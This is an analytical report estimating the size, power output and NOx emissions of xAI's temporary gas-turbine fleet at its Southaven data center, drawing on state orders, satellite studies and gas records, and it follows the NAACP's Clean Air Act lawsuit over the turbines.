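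The emails give planned arrivals as well as completed ones, so photographs help check the count. An aerial photograph from October 31 shows 18 turbines, and satellite images from February to April 2026 show at least 27. The photographs can also help identify the models, because the SMT-130s have round exhaust stacks and the TM2500s have rectangular ones. SCR adds a large, boxy exhaust duct and, on these turbines, a stack at least as tall as a three-story building.

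The fleet grew much faster in the spring. A satellite image showed 33 turbines on April 14, the day the NAACP sued. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines*, the state regulator confirmed 46 in May, and WIRED reported 57 by the middle of that month. The state order of July 2026 lists 69.

The order makes it possible to estimate the capacity at each earlier date. Gauld and colleagues report that it lists 1,770.72 MW in total, including 1,540 MW from the 55 turbines without SCR. Those turbines average 28 MW each, and the 14 with SCR average 16.48 MW. All the turbines added after December lacked SCR, so the table applies these averages to the counts from December onward.

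| Date | Turbines | Basis for the count | Nameplate capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | 18, one still to arrive | Consultant's email | 400.5, as reported |
| December 2025 | 27 | Consultant's email | About 595 |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Satellite image | About 763 |
| May 2026 | 46 | State regulator | About 1,127 |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | WIRED | About 1,435 |
| July 2026 | 69 | State order | 1,771, as listed |

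The estimates are consistent with those of Qiang and colleagues, who put the fleet's capacity below 0.7 GW through March, at 1.0 GW in April and at 1.5 GW in May. Between December and July the number of turbines rose by a factor of 2.6, but their total capacity tripled because the new turbines were larger. Multiplying the final count by the average capacity of the first 27 turbines would give about 1,520 MW, which is 14 percent too low.

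### Fifteen turbines running in January

Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven in late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA issued its rule. Its footage shows 15 of the 27 unpermitted turbines running. Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement chief, called this "a violation of the law."

The count also shows why installed capacity can overstate the power in use. By the ratings in the complaint, the 15 smallest turbines on site could produce 204 MW and the 15 largest 339 MW. The whole fleet's 495 MW was therefore 1.5 to 2.4 times the output at that moment if the 15 running turbines were at full power, and a higher multiple if they were not.

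Some of the other turbines were probably not ready. In December, the consultant told the state that the nine new turbines wouldn't run until they had pollution controls, and on January 8 workers still hadn't finished installing SCR on the SMT-130s among them. Public records that Floodlight obtained show that 18 turbines had been in use since at least November, so the 15 in the footage may have been most of the turbines that xAI could run.

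An earlier thermal image, from October 31, shows at least nine of the first 18 turbines running (five SMT-130s and four TM2500s). Together they could supply about 153 to 165 MW. Five days later, the consultant wrote in an email that all the Solar turbines were operating with SCR and all the TM2500s with treated water, which lowers NOx. The NAACP takes this to mean that all 18 were powering the data center by November. The consultant could also have been describing the pollution controls on each type of turbine, without meaning that all 18 ran at once.

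### The permit for the permanent plant

MZX Tech applied for an air permit for a different set of turbines on August 22, 2025, and revised the application in January 2026. The state issued the permit on March 11, less than seven months after the original application. In that time, xAI installed 27 temporary turbines.

Besides SCR, the permit requires continuous monitoring of NOx emissions from the 41 permanent turbines, which total about 1,240 MW. With these controls, MZX Tech expected the plant to emit almost 425 tons of NOx a year. The NAACP calculates that the 33 temporary turbines on site in April could emit about 2,508 tons, although they had much less capacity than the permanent plant would. By July, the temporary fleet's nameplate capacity had grown to 43 percent above that of the planned permanent plant.

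### The state order that lists every turbine

The first temporary turbines arrived on August 1, 2025, so their 12 months were almost up when the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality issued an agreed order on July 30, 2026. The order, an enforceable agreement between the regulator and the company, lists all 69 turbines in an appendix.

The order allows 13 of the 14 turbines with SCR to stay through the end of 2026. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) reports that the state gave some units five more months because the permanent turbines were late. The order also bars new temporary turbines after July 15, 2026, but doesn't cap the fleet's total emissions.

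The commission amended the order on September 11, and most of the turbines without SCR now have deadlines between March and July 2027. By then, xAI will have had temporary turbines in Southaven for nearly two years. If xAI meets the current deadlines, the temporary fleet will total no more than 1,540 MW at the start of January, because the authorization for every turbine with SCR will have expired.

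That drop wouldn't show that Colossus 2 needs less power, since permanent turbines may replace those removed. Commercial records suggest that xAI expects to need the power for years. Qiang and colleagues found a seven-year initial contract between xAI and the company that leases the turbines, and rights to transport gas to the site through 2035. An analyst should therefore check what is replacing a turbine before using its retirement date to lower the estimate for the data center.

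The roster's main weakness is that it became available almost a year after the first turbines arrived. By then, an estimate made from the emails or photographs could have gone out of date several times. The roster also exists because the temporary turbines were about to exceed their permitted stay, so Mississippi might never have needed to list them if the permanent plant had been ready on time.

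### Comparing the turbines with Colossus 2

Gauld and colleagues, citing a report by Corey Trinetti of Measured AI, put Colossus 2 at roughly 770,000 chips and nearly 1 GW of computing power in July 2026. Epoch AI lists the site at 946 MW of IT power and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, the most computing performance of any data center it tracks.

Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW of IT power implies a facility load of about 1,135 to 1,324 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The turbines' nameplate capacity of about 1,771 MW is 447 to 636 MW higher than that.

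This much excess capacity is normal for a plant that supplies a data center by itself. The load is 64 to 75 percent of nameplate capacity, near the middle of the 55 to 85 percent range for sites that run entirely on their own turbines. Hot weather accounts for much of the excess. If the turbines lose 15 percent of their output on a hot day, as in the earlier worked example, the fleet can produce about 1,505 MW.

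Spare turbines could account for most or all of the rest. At an average hot-weather output of 21.8 MW per turbine, Colossus 2 would need 53 to 61 turbines at full load, leaving eight to 16 spares. Eight or nine spares would give roughly the reliability in the worked example, so xAI would have about as many as it needs at the upper estimate of the load and nearly twice as many at the lower estimate.

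xAI may also have brought in turbines before it needed them. Gauld and colleagues found that emissions lagged behind new capacity, which suggests that xAI was running only part of the fleet as it grew. The company is also planning a third data center, Colossus 3, beside Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 already draws some power from the grid, even more of the turbine capacity is spare.

The next table shows what an analyst would have estimated from each record. To get the estimates, we multiply nameplate capacity by the 55 to 85 percent range, then divide by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The last column assumes Blackwell chips that each need 2.09 to 2.22 kW of IT power.

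| Turbines counted | Capacity (MW) | Facility load (MW) | IT power (MW) | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 in the permit | 1,240 | 682–1,054 | 487–878 | 219,000–420,000 |
| 69 in the state order | 1,771 | 974–1,505 | 696–1,254 | 313,000–600,000 |
| Both fleets together | 3,011 | 1,656–2,559 | 1,183–2,133 | 533,000–1,021,000 |

Only the range from the state order includes Epoch AI's 946 MW. Using the permit alone would underestimate IT power by 7 to 49 percent. Adding the two fleets would overestimate it by at least 25 percent, and possibly by more than 100 percent.

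The permanent plant's 1,240 MW is close to the facility load, which leaves little or no spare capacity. Once the temporary turbines are gone, xAI will probably need grid power, batteries or more generators to run Colossus 2 reliably at its current size. The permit doesn't show which xAI will choose.

### The 770,000 chips don't fit the power

The reported chip count is harder to reconcile with the power figures. Dividing 946 MW by 770,000 chips gives 1.23 kW per chip, but an H100 needs 1.45 kW, including its share of the server and network, and the newer Blackwell chips need more than 2 kW.

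Epoch AI's figures imply a lower count. A Blackwell chip performs like 2.53 H100s, so 1.112 million H100-equivalents would be about 440,000 Blackwells. At 2.09 to 2.22 kW each, they would need 919 to 976 MW, close to the 946 MW in the same entry. These figures are consistent with each other, though probably not independent.

The 770,000 chips may include those at Colossus 1, because Trinetti's report is about the whole Colossus cluster. Anthropic said the first site has more than 220,000 chips, which would leave about 550,000 for Colossus 2. If they were all Blackwells, those chips would still need 1,150 to 1,220 MW of IT power. That is at least a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate, so some of the chips might not have been running yet, or the count might include chips that xAI had ordered but not installed.

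The turbine capacity can't distinguish 440,000 Blackwells from 550,000. About 550,000 would have a facility load of 1,380 to 1,710 MW, and the fleet could supply the lower part of that range in hot weather. But a fleet sized for 440,000 chips with ample spares would have the same roster. Running 770,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 alone would take at least 1,930 MW, more than the turbines' full nameplate capacity, so an analyst can reject that figure unless the site has another large source of power.

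### The NAACP's lawsuit

On February 13, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi conference notified xAI that they intended to sue, and they filed suit in federal court on April 14. They argue that xAI needed a state permit before building the turbines, as well as the stricter federal permit for a major source. The 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. The NAACP also objects to the formaldehyde emissions, which it estimates at about 19 tons a year, above the 10-ton threshold.

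The plaintiffs want the court to stop xAI from operating the turbines until it has permits and proper pollution controls, and to impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged NOx emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year, about three times the estimate for the first 27 turbines. Turbine capacity also tripled between December and July, so the new estimate probably covers the larger fleet. Like the first estimate, it may describe what the turbines could emit if they ran all year, rather than measured emissions.

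xAI argues that the turbines are mobile and that it relied on Mississippi's determination. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) adds that the company disputes the NAACP's right to sue on behalf of its members and argues that the states have primary responsibility for applying air quality standards. xAI also contends that only the executive branch can enforce federal law, which would make the Clean Air Act's provision for lawsuits by private citizens unconstitutional.

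On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The department argues in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the government controls enforcement of the Act, and that a private group can't seek penalties payable to the US Treasury over the government's objection. It also argues that cutting off xAI's power would threaten national security because the military uses the company's AI. xAI later told a federal appeals court that the military relies on its chatbot, Grok, for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

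EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin backed the motion in July. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes the addition as correcting an apparent mistake in the original filing. The EPA thus supported ending the case even though its own January rule rejected the exemption. The two positions are compatible because the motion is about who may enforce the law, but the agency's support made it less likely that the EPA would enforce the permit requirement itself.

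### The October rulings

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown allowed the EPA administrator to join the case but refused to let the government dismiss it. According to Lin, she wrote that Congress intended citizens to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act. The government had appealed in September, before she ruled, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that Brown found that appeal premature and that the appeals court declined to pause the case.

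Brown gave the government until October 23 to file a pleading if it wanted to take part. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP. The department asks the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit, so the question Brown had just decided may come before the court again.

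On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She found that the turbines are "not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan and that the NAACP has the right to sue. She rejected the constitutional argument because citizens sue under the Act in their own name to address harm to themselves.

The ruling on mobile sources weakens xAI's defense that it relied on the state's letter. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position. But that position didn't bind the court, because Mississippi's plan adopts federal rules under which the plant is not mobile. The NAACP still has to prove its case, and neither October ruling ordered xAI to shut down the turbines.

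News reports of the ruling gave different turbine counts. One quoted the NAACP's lawyers as counting "at least 35" turbines at Colossus, which matches their 2025 count for Colossus 1. The complaint lists 27 at Southaven, and the fleet had 69 by the time of the ruling. Using 35 as the Southaven count at that time would miss about half of the turbines.

### What the outcome would mean for disclosure

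If the NAACP wins, companies in Mississippi will have a strong reason to apply for permits before bringing in trailer-mounted turbines. Analysts could then find a list of machines and their emission limits before a site starts running. The same could happen in other states whose plans use the same federal definitions, although a district court's ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

A final judgment in the Southaven lawsuit may come too late to produce an ordinary permit file for the temporary turbines, most of which are due to leave by July 2027. The lawsuit could still make other records public. The NAACP can request operating logs and fuel data from xAI during the case, and any that it files as evidence could show how hard the turbines ran. The consultant's emails are already easier to find because the NAACP attached them to its complaint.

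The penalties alone might not change how companies behave. At $124,426 a day, one continuous violation would cost about $45 million a year. Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center comes to about $4.8 billion a year over five years, so a developer could rationally pay a year's penalty to open a similar site a few days earlier. The penalty would be higher if the court found several violations, but an order to stop the turbines would be a much stronger deterrent.

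If xAI wins on appeal and the turbines count as mobile, other companies could install large plants the same way, without an application or public notice. An analyst would then have to request the regulator's emails, check overhead images of the site and look for orders that extend the turbines' stay. The equipment lessor's securities filings would also matter more, since they may give the contracted capacity even when no permit exists.

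A victory for the Justice Department could end the case without a ruling on whether the turbines need permits. Companies would then know that the government can stop a citizen's lawsuit against a project it supports. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that federal intervention would matter more in cases where regulators have declined to act. A ruling for the NAACP would confirm that a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily prevent private enforcement.

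The EPA could change the rules before the court cases end. Its January standards exclude portable turbines that meet future emission standards for nonroad engines, and a proposed rule for such turbines entered White House review in October 2026. Manufacturers usually certify nonroad engines by model, so a certificate would list a turbine's emission limits but not its location. Unless the rule or a state requires operators to report each site, certified turbines could be as hard to count as xAI's temporary fleet, though they could also be cleaner.

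## Checking how hard the turbines run, from pollution and gas flow

The state order gives the capacity of the Southaven turbines, and a thermal image shows which of them are hot at one moment. Neither gives the fleet's load factor, its average output over a period divided by its nameplate capacity. The operator's reported hours suggest a load factor of about 40 percent from April to July 2026, and gas deliveries later that summer suggest a similar one. Two satellite studies estimate the turbines' NOx emissions, but one estimate is four times the other, so an estimate of power based on NOx alone could be badly wrong.

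### What the satellite measures

Both studies use TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes North America every hour during daylight. It can do this because its satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

TEMPO measures sunlight that the ground and air scatter back to space. Nitrogen dioxide (NO2), one of the two gases that make up NOx, absorbs some of the violet and blue light. According to *High-resolution geostationary satellite observations of free tropospheric NO2 over North America* (2025), researchers use wavelengths from 405 to 465 nanometers to work out how much NO2 the light has passed through, then convert the result into a column, the number of NO2 molecules above each square centimeter of ground.

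An NO2 column doesn't give the turbines' emission rate directly, because their NO2 builds up on calm days and spreads out on windy ones, and traffic, aircraft and other power plants add more. Each TEMPO pixel also covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, which is far too large to separate one turbine from another. Both studies therefore combine hundreds of scans, but in different ways.

### From a plume to an emission rate

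Gauld and colleagues estimated Southaven's emissions for every two weeks from August 2025 to August 2026. Their method has six steps:

1. Select scans with little cloud and a wind of at least 3 meters per second.
2. Rotate each scan so that the wind always points the same way, then average the scans. The plume falls in the same place each time, while random noise partly cancels out.
3. Subtract a similar average from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived, to remove the city's own pollution.
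4. Add up the remaining NO2 along lines across the plume at several distances, and multiply each total by the wind speed.
5. Average the highest fifth of these results. Near the turbines, much of the NOx is still nitric oxide, which the NO2 measurement misses. Far downwind, much of the NO2 has already reacted to form other compounds.
6. Multiply by 1.38 to account for the nitric oxide that remains in the middle of the plume.

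If a one-meter length of the plume contains 20 grams of NO2 and the wind blows at 5 meters per second, the wind carries 100 grams past a fixed line every second, or 360 kg an hour. Multiplying by 1.38 converts this to about 497 kg of NOx an hour.

To test the method, the researchers applied it to seven US power plants with monitors in their stacks. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and by 1.44 to 1.89 at individual plants. The researchers therefore multiplied the Southaven results by 1.78, which raised the average after February 2026 from 489 to 870 ± 165 kg of NOx an hour.

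The first plume detected, in December 2025, was 530 ± 220 kg an hour. The highest two-week estimate was about 1,250 ± 235 kg an hour, in August 2026. The permit for the 41 permanent turbines allows about 47 kg an hour.

### Comparing the site with other places and years

Qiang and colleagues examined whether NO2 near the turbines had risen unusually and whether the turbines were the cause. They averaged the NO2 columns within 5 kilometers of the site and subtracted the average for a reference area 10 to 20 kilometers away. The reference area consists of 201 grid cells, weighted to resemble the land around the turbines in roads, traffic, land use and earlier NO2 levels. The subtraction largely removes pollution that affects the whole region.

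They then paired each scan from 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. From April to July, the difference between the air near the site and the reference area grew by 1.10 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter (95 percent confidence interval, 0.58 × 10¹⁵ to 1.66 × 10¹⁵), about half of the earlier average column near the site. From August to September, it grew by 2.69 × 10¹⁵.

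A second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, allowed a comparison with 655 other urban locations. The researchers scored each location as follows:

score = (2026 difference − average difference in 2020–2025) ÷ (usual variation between years + uncertainty of the 2026 figure)

Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. The highest score anywhere in the previous six years was 2.68, near Green Bay, Wisconsin.

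Several tests point to the turbines as the source. The added NO2 extended downwind, fell by half within about 4 kilometers, and increased as xAI brought in more turbines without SCR. The same method found no increase in mid-2025, when construction had begun but the turbines hadn't arrived, so construction doesn't explain the added NO2. A Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) gas plant is 1.5 kilometers away, but it would have had to emit about 65 times its reported amount to produce the increase.

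This is strong evidence that the turbines were running and polluting the air, but the comparison doesn't produce an emission rate. Qiang and colleagues relied on an engineering inventory for that.

### An inventory built from operating hours

The inventory estimates each turbine's NOx from its size and use:

NOx = capacity × load fraction × hours running × heat rate × NOx per unit of fuel

The load fraction is the turbine's output while running, as a share of its capacity. For the hours, the researchers used a table that xAI's consultant sent to the state regulator on July 10, 2026. It covers June and the first 60 units on the state's roster, one of which, according to an amended version of the order, never arrived. The other 59 ran for a total of 21,439 hours:

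| Turbine model | Number | Share of June hours running |
|---|---|---|
| SMT-130, with SCR | 14 | 71% |
| TM2500 Gen 6 | 7 | 81% |
| TM2500 Gen 7 | 5 | 60% |
| TM2500 Gen 8 | 11 | 54% |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 12 | 12% |
| Other models | 10 | 38% |
| **All turbines** | **59** | **50%** |

These shares count every turbine as present all month, so they are slightly low for the few that arrived in June. On average, about 30 of the 59 turbines were running. The FT8s were mostly idle, even though the state order shows all 12 on site by May 9. They could have been spares, or xAI might not have finished connecting them.

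The consultant's table doesn't give output, so the researchers assumed that a running turbine runs at 80 percent of capacity. They also assumed that each model ran for the same share of time in April, May and July as in June. They took emission factors mainly from permit documents, manufacturers' specifications and EPA's standard figures.

The result is an average of 216 kg of NOx an hour from April to July. A load fraction of 60 percent would give 162 kg, and 100 percent would give 269 kg.

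### Working back from NOx to power

In the inventory, the turbines without SCR emit 98 percent of the NOx and generate 78 percent of the electricity. They average 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. An analyst can use these figures to turn the hourly emissions back into power:

- 98 percent of 216 kg is about 212 kg an hour from the turbines without SCR.
- Dividing 212 by 0.46 gives an average output of 460 MW from those turbines.
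- Dividing 460 MW by 0.78 gives 590 MW for the whole fleet.

The fleet's average capacity on site over those four months was 1,473 MW, which makes the load factor 40 percent.

However, this calculation only recovers the output the researchers assumed when they built the inventory. The study's supplement lists 1,726 gigawatt-hours of generation for April to July, and dividing that by the 2,928 hours in the period gives the same 590 MW. The real evidence is the consultant's operating hours for June, which are consistent with an average of about 440 to 740 MW, or 30 to 50 percent of capacity, if the turbines ran at 60 to 100 percent load.

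A load factor of 40 percent is plausible for a plant of this kind. Multiplying the 55 to 85 percent range for peak load by Epoch AI's 60 to 80 percent for average use gives an expected load factor of 33 to 68 percent.

For the higher satellite figure, the same conversion gives more power than the turbines' installed capacity. At 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour, 870 kg an hour would require about 1.9 GW from the turbines without SCR. Gauld and colleagues put the average installed capacity of those turbines at 934 MW over their study period, and even the full fleet of late July had only about 1.5 GW without SCR.

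They calculate a rate of 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour by dividing their emissions figure by the 934 MW, which assumes that every turbine without SCR ran at full output all the time. If those turbines ran at 37 percent of capacity, as in the inventory, the rate would be about 2.5 kg, which is higher than the roughly 1.5 to 1.6 kg that EPA's standard factor gives for a gas turbine with no NOx controls.

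### What gas deliveries add

Gas deliveries are better evidence of power, because a turbine's fuel use depends much less on its pollution controls. The Southaven site receives gas from an interstate pipeline, Texas Gas Transmission, which posts the quantity scheduled for delivery each day. The usual unit is the dekatherm, equal to 1 million Btu. The conversion is:

average output in MW = dekatherms per day ÷ 24 ÷ million Btu per megawatt-hour

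For example, 200,000 dekatherms of gas a day would support about 760 MW at a heat rate of 11 million Btu per megawatt-hour, or 830 MW at 10 million.

Qiang and colleagues used the gas deliveries from July 13 to September 30 to check their NOx inventory. They divided the gas between the turbine types, tried heat rates from 9 to 13 million Btu per megawatt-hour, and applied emission rates measured at two similar turbines in California. This gave 181 to 309 kg of NOx an hour, which includes the inventory's figure of 216 kg. The agreement is only approximate, because the two figures cover different months and the fleet was larger in late summer.

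Reversing their calculation gives about 500 to 790 MW from the turbines without SCR. Adding the 127 MW that the inventory assigns to the turbines with SCR brings the fleet's output to about 630 to 920 MW, or 36 to 53 percent of its capacity at the time. Unlike the 590 MW estimate, this one depends on the consultant's hours only for the turbines with SCR.

It also fits Epoch AI's estimate of the size of Colossus 2, which implies an average draw of about 680 to 1,060 MW if the site runs at the same 60 to 80 percent of peak. The overlap supports that estimate, but both ranges are too wide to narrow down the number of chips.

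Pipeline records can also help date an expansion. The site's contracted pipeline capacity increased on May 7, 2026, in the same month that the turbine fleet reached 1.5 GW. But a site doesn't always burn the amount of gas scheduled for it, and the records for a delivery point don't separate one group of turbines from another. Once the permanent turbines start up at Southaven, their fuel could appear in the same total. A data center that buys gas from a local utility may have no public daily figure.

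### Why the NOx figures differ by a factor of four

The next table gives the main NOx figures in the same unit. The NAACP's two figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit if they ran all year.

| Basis | Turbines or period | NOx (kg per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, Qiang and colleagues | April–July 2026 | 216 |
| Gas deliveries, Qiang and colleagues | July 13–September 30, 2026 | 181–309 |
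| Maximum in the NAACP's court brief | 33 turbines | 260 |
| Maximum alleged later, reported by Tom's Hardware | Larger fleet | More than 520 |
| Satellite plume before correction, Gauld and colleagues | March to mid-August 2026 | 489 |
| Satellite plume after correction, Gauld and colleagues | March to mid-August 2026 | 870 ± 165 |

Running the turbines harder can't explain the gap. If every turbine without SCR had run at full output from April to July, the fleet would have emitted about 580 kg an hour at the inventory's rates, still below 705 kg, the lower end of 870 ± 165. TEMPO's lack of night observations can't fully explain the gap either, because even if xAI ran everything by day and much less at night, daytime emissions wouldn't reach 870 kg an hour at those rates.

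The difference in dates doesn't explain the discrepancy either. The plume study's average includes March, when the fleet was much smaller, so it should, if anything, be lower than the April–July average.

The satellite correction accounts for part of the gap. Without the factor of 1.78, the plume estimate would be 489 kg an hour, or 2.3 times the inventory. Gauld and colleagues derived the factor from remote power plants with little other pollution nearby, so it may not apply to a site beside Memphis. They used upwind air as the background for those plants, but for Southaven they had to subtract an earlier picture of the city, scaled to match the upwind air. Any change in Memphis's own pollution since that picture could be included in the plume estimate.

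Removing the correction would be hard to justify, because other researchers have also found that TEMPO underestimates power plant emissions. One group found a bias of about 30 percent with an improved version of the data, and another found 75 percent with an older version.

The December result is a stronger reason to suspect that the plume estimates are too high. Southaven then had about 345 MW of turbines without SCR. Running at full output and the inventory's emission rate, they could have emitted only about 160 kg an hour, but the plume estimate was 530 kg an hour. That estimate is uncertain enough that the two figures could still be compatible, but Qiang and colleagues also found only a small increase in NO2 through March.

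The inventory could instead be too low. It relies on manufacturers' specifications for most of the turbines without SCR. These turbines control NOx by injecting water into the flame, and they could emit far more than specified if the injection works poorly or if they start and stop often. With no water injection, the inventory's 460 MW would produce about 700 to 750 kg of NOx an hour, close to the satellite figure. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the state order requires xAI to keep the controls running.

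The agreement with the gas deliveries doesn't settle the question, because the gas calculation uses emission rates from another plant. It tests how much fuel the Southaven turbines burned but not how cleanly they burned it.

The test that ruled out TVA's plant gives another reason to doubt the inventory. That plant emitted about 20.5 kg of NOx an hour from April to June 2026. According to the study's plume model, a source near the turbines would have to emit 65 times as much, or about 1,300 kg an hour, to produce the observed increase in NO2. Other assumptions in the model give about 1,100 to 1,800 kg. Qiang and colleagues did this calculation only to rule out TVA, and a model of one plant's plume is a rough substitute for a model of 54 turbines. Still, their satellite data seem to imply several times more NOx than their inventory.

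The main disagreement is therefore between the satellite measurements and the engineering figures. The true emissions probably lie between 216 and 870 kg an hour, with some error in both estimates. Tests in the exhaust stacks of a few turbines without SCR would narrow the range more than another satellite study would.

The gas evidence matters more than this dispute for estimating the number of chips. The highest plume estimate, 1,250 kg of NOx an hour, overlaps with the gas record in early August. Even at the top of the gas-based range for power, that rate would imply at least 1.6 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. Emissions that high would mean the turbines were dirtier than the inventory assumes, and wouldn't justify a larger estimate of the data center.

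### Plants that the satellite can't see

Under the conditions at Southaven from April to July, Qiang and colleagues could have detected emissions of about 100 kg an hour. A reliable detection, with an 80 percent chance of success, would take about 150 kg. Whether a plant reaches that level depends more on its controls than on its size:

| Turbines | NOx (kg per megawatt-hour) | Average output that emits 100 kg an hour (MW) |
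|---|---|---|
| Southaven, without SCR | 0.46 | About 220 |
| Southaven, with SCR | 0.04 | About 2,500 |
| Stargate Abilene, with SCR | 0.02 | About 5,000 |

The Abilene rate comes from stack tests of seven turbines. The satellite comparison found no significant increase in NO2 there in 2026, but the campus has only 360 MW of turbines, whose emissions would be undetectable by satellite even at full output, so the result doesn't show that they were idle.

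The permanent Southaven plant will also be too clean for TEMPO to detect. As its turbines replace the temporary ones, NO2 around the site should fall sharply even if Colossus 2 uses as much power as before.

Pollution from other sources can mask emissions that would otherwise be detectable. NO2 around Colossus 1 rose slightly in the fall of 2024, when its unpermitted turbines were running. But TVA's Allen gas plant is 1.7 kilometers away, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from xAI.

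Even at a site with a clear signal, NO2 doesn't track power closely. The NO2 increase at Southaven was 2.4 times as large in August and September as in April to July, but the capacity without SCR grew by only about 20 percent. Weaker winds explain about a third of the difference. Assuming that NO2 rises in proportion to power would have implied that Colossus 2 more than doubled its demand in a few weeks.

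Satellite detection can also come late. When Qiang and colleagues added observations month by month, the increase became statistically clear only in May 2026, nine months after the first turbines arrived. Aerial photographs had already shown 18 turbines by October 2025.

### Who has to publish hourly data

EPA publishes hourly output, fuel use and emissions for many ordinary power plants in its Clean Air Markets database, so an analyst doesn't need a satellite for them. The reporting rules generally cover fossil-fuel units that sell electricity and have a generator larger than 25 MW. TVA's two plants near Memphis report this way, as did the seven plants in the satellite calibration.

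There are no published hourly emissions data for the temporary Southaven turbines. A plant that supplies only its own data center may fall outside the reporting rules because it sells no electricity. Small size can also exempt a turbine, and 32 of the 69 turbines on the state's list have a nameplate capacity of 25 MW or less.

Continuous monitor readings aren't always published either. Unless the permanent Southaven plant has to report to EPA's database, an analyst may need to request its monitor readings from the state. MDEQ's online record for the site is the first place to check for compliance reports.

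The reporting requirements for the temporary turbines are much lighter. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* requires a report every two weeks on which turbines xAI has shut down. It also requires emissions tests on the 14 turbines with SCR, followed by continuous temperature and pressure readings, which could show when those turbines are running. It requires no emissions tests or operating data for the 55 turbines without SCR, even though they produce nearly all the NOx.

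| Record | What it shows about use | Available for the temporary turbines? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly data from stack monitors | Output, fuel and NOx in every hour | No |
| Stack tests | Output and NOx during a few test runs | Required only for the 14 with SCR |
| Operating hours | How long each turbine ran, but not its output | Yes, for June 2026 |
| Pipeline postings | Gas scheduled for the whole site each day | Yes |
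| Satellite NO2 | Whether a large plant without SCR is running | Yes |

Operating hours and gas postings are most useful together, because the hours show which turbines ran and the gas limits how much power they could have produced. The consultant prepared a table for June even though the order doesn't require one, so tables for other months may exist, and an analyst could ask the state for them. With hours and gas for the same month, the analyst could test the assumed 80 percent load fraction.

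Mississippi made emissions tests a condition of letting Southaven's 14 cleanest turbines stay, and it could have asked for the same tests on the other 55. The Clarke County Tribune therefore overstated the problem when it wrote, in a report on the 46 turbines there in May, that without permits the state has no way to measure the site's toxic releases.
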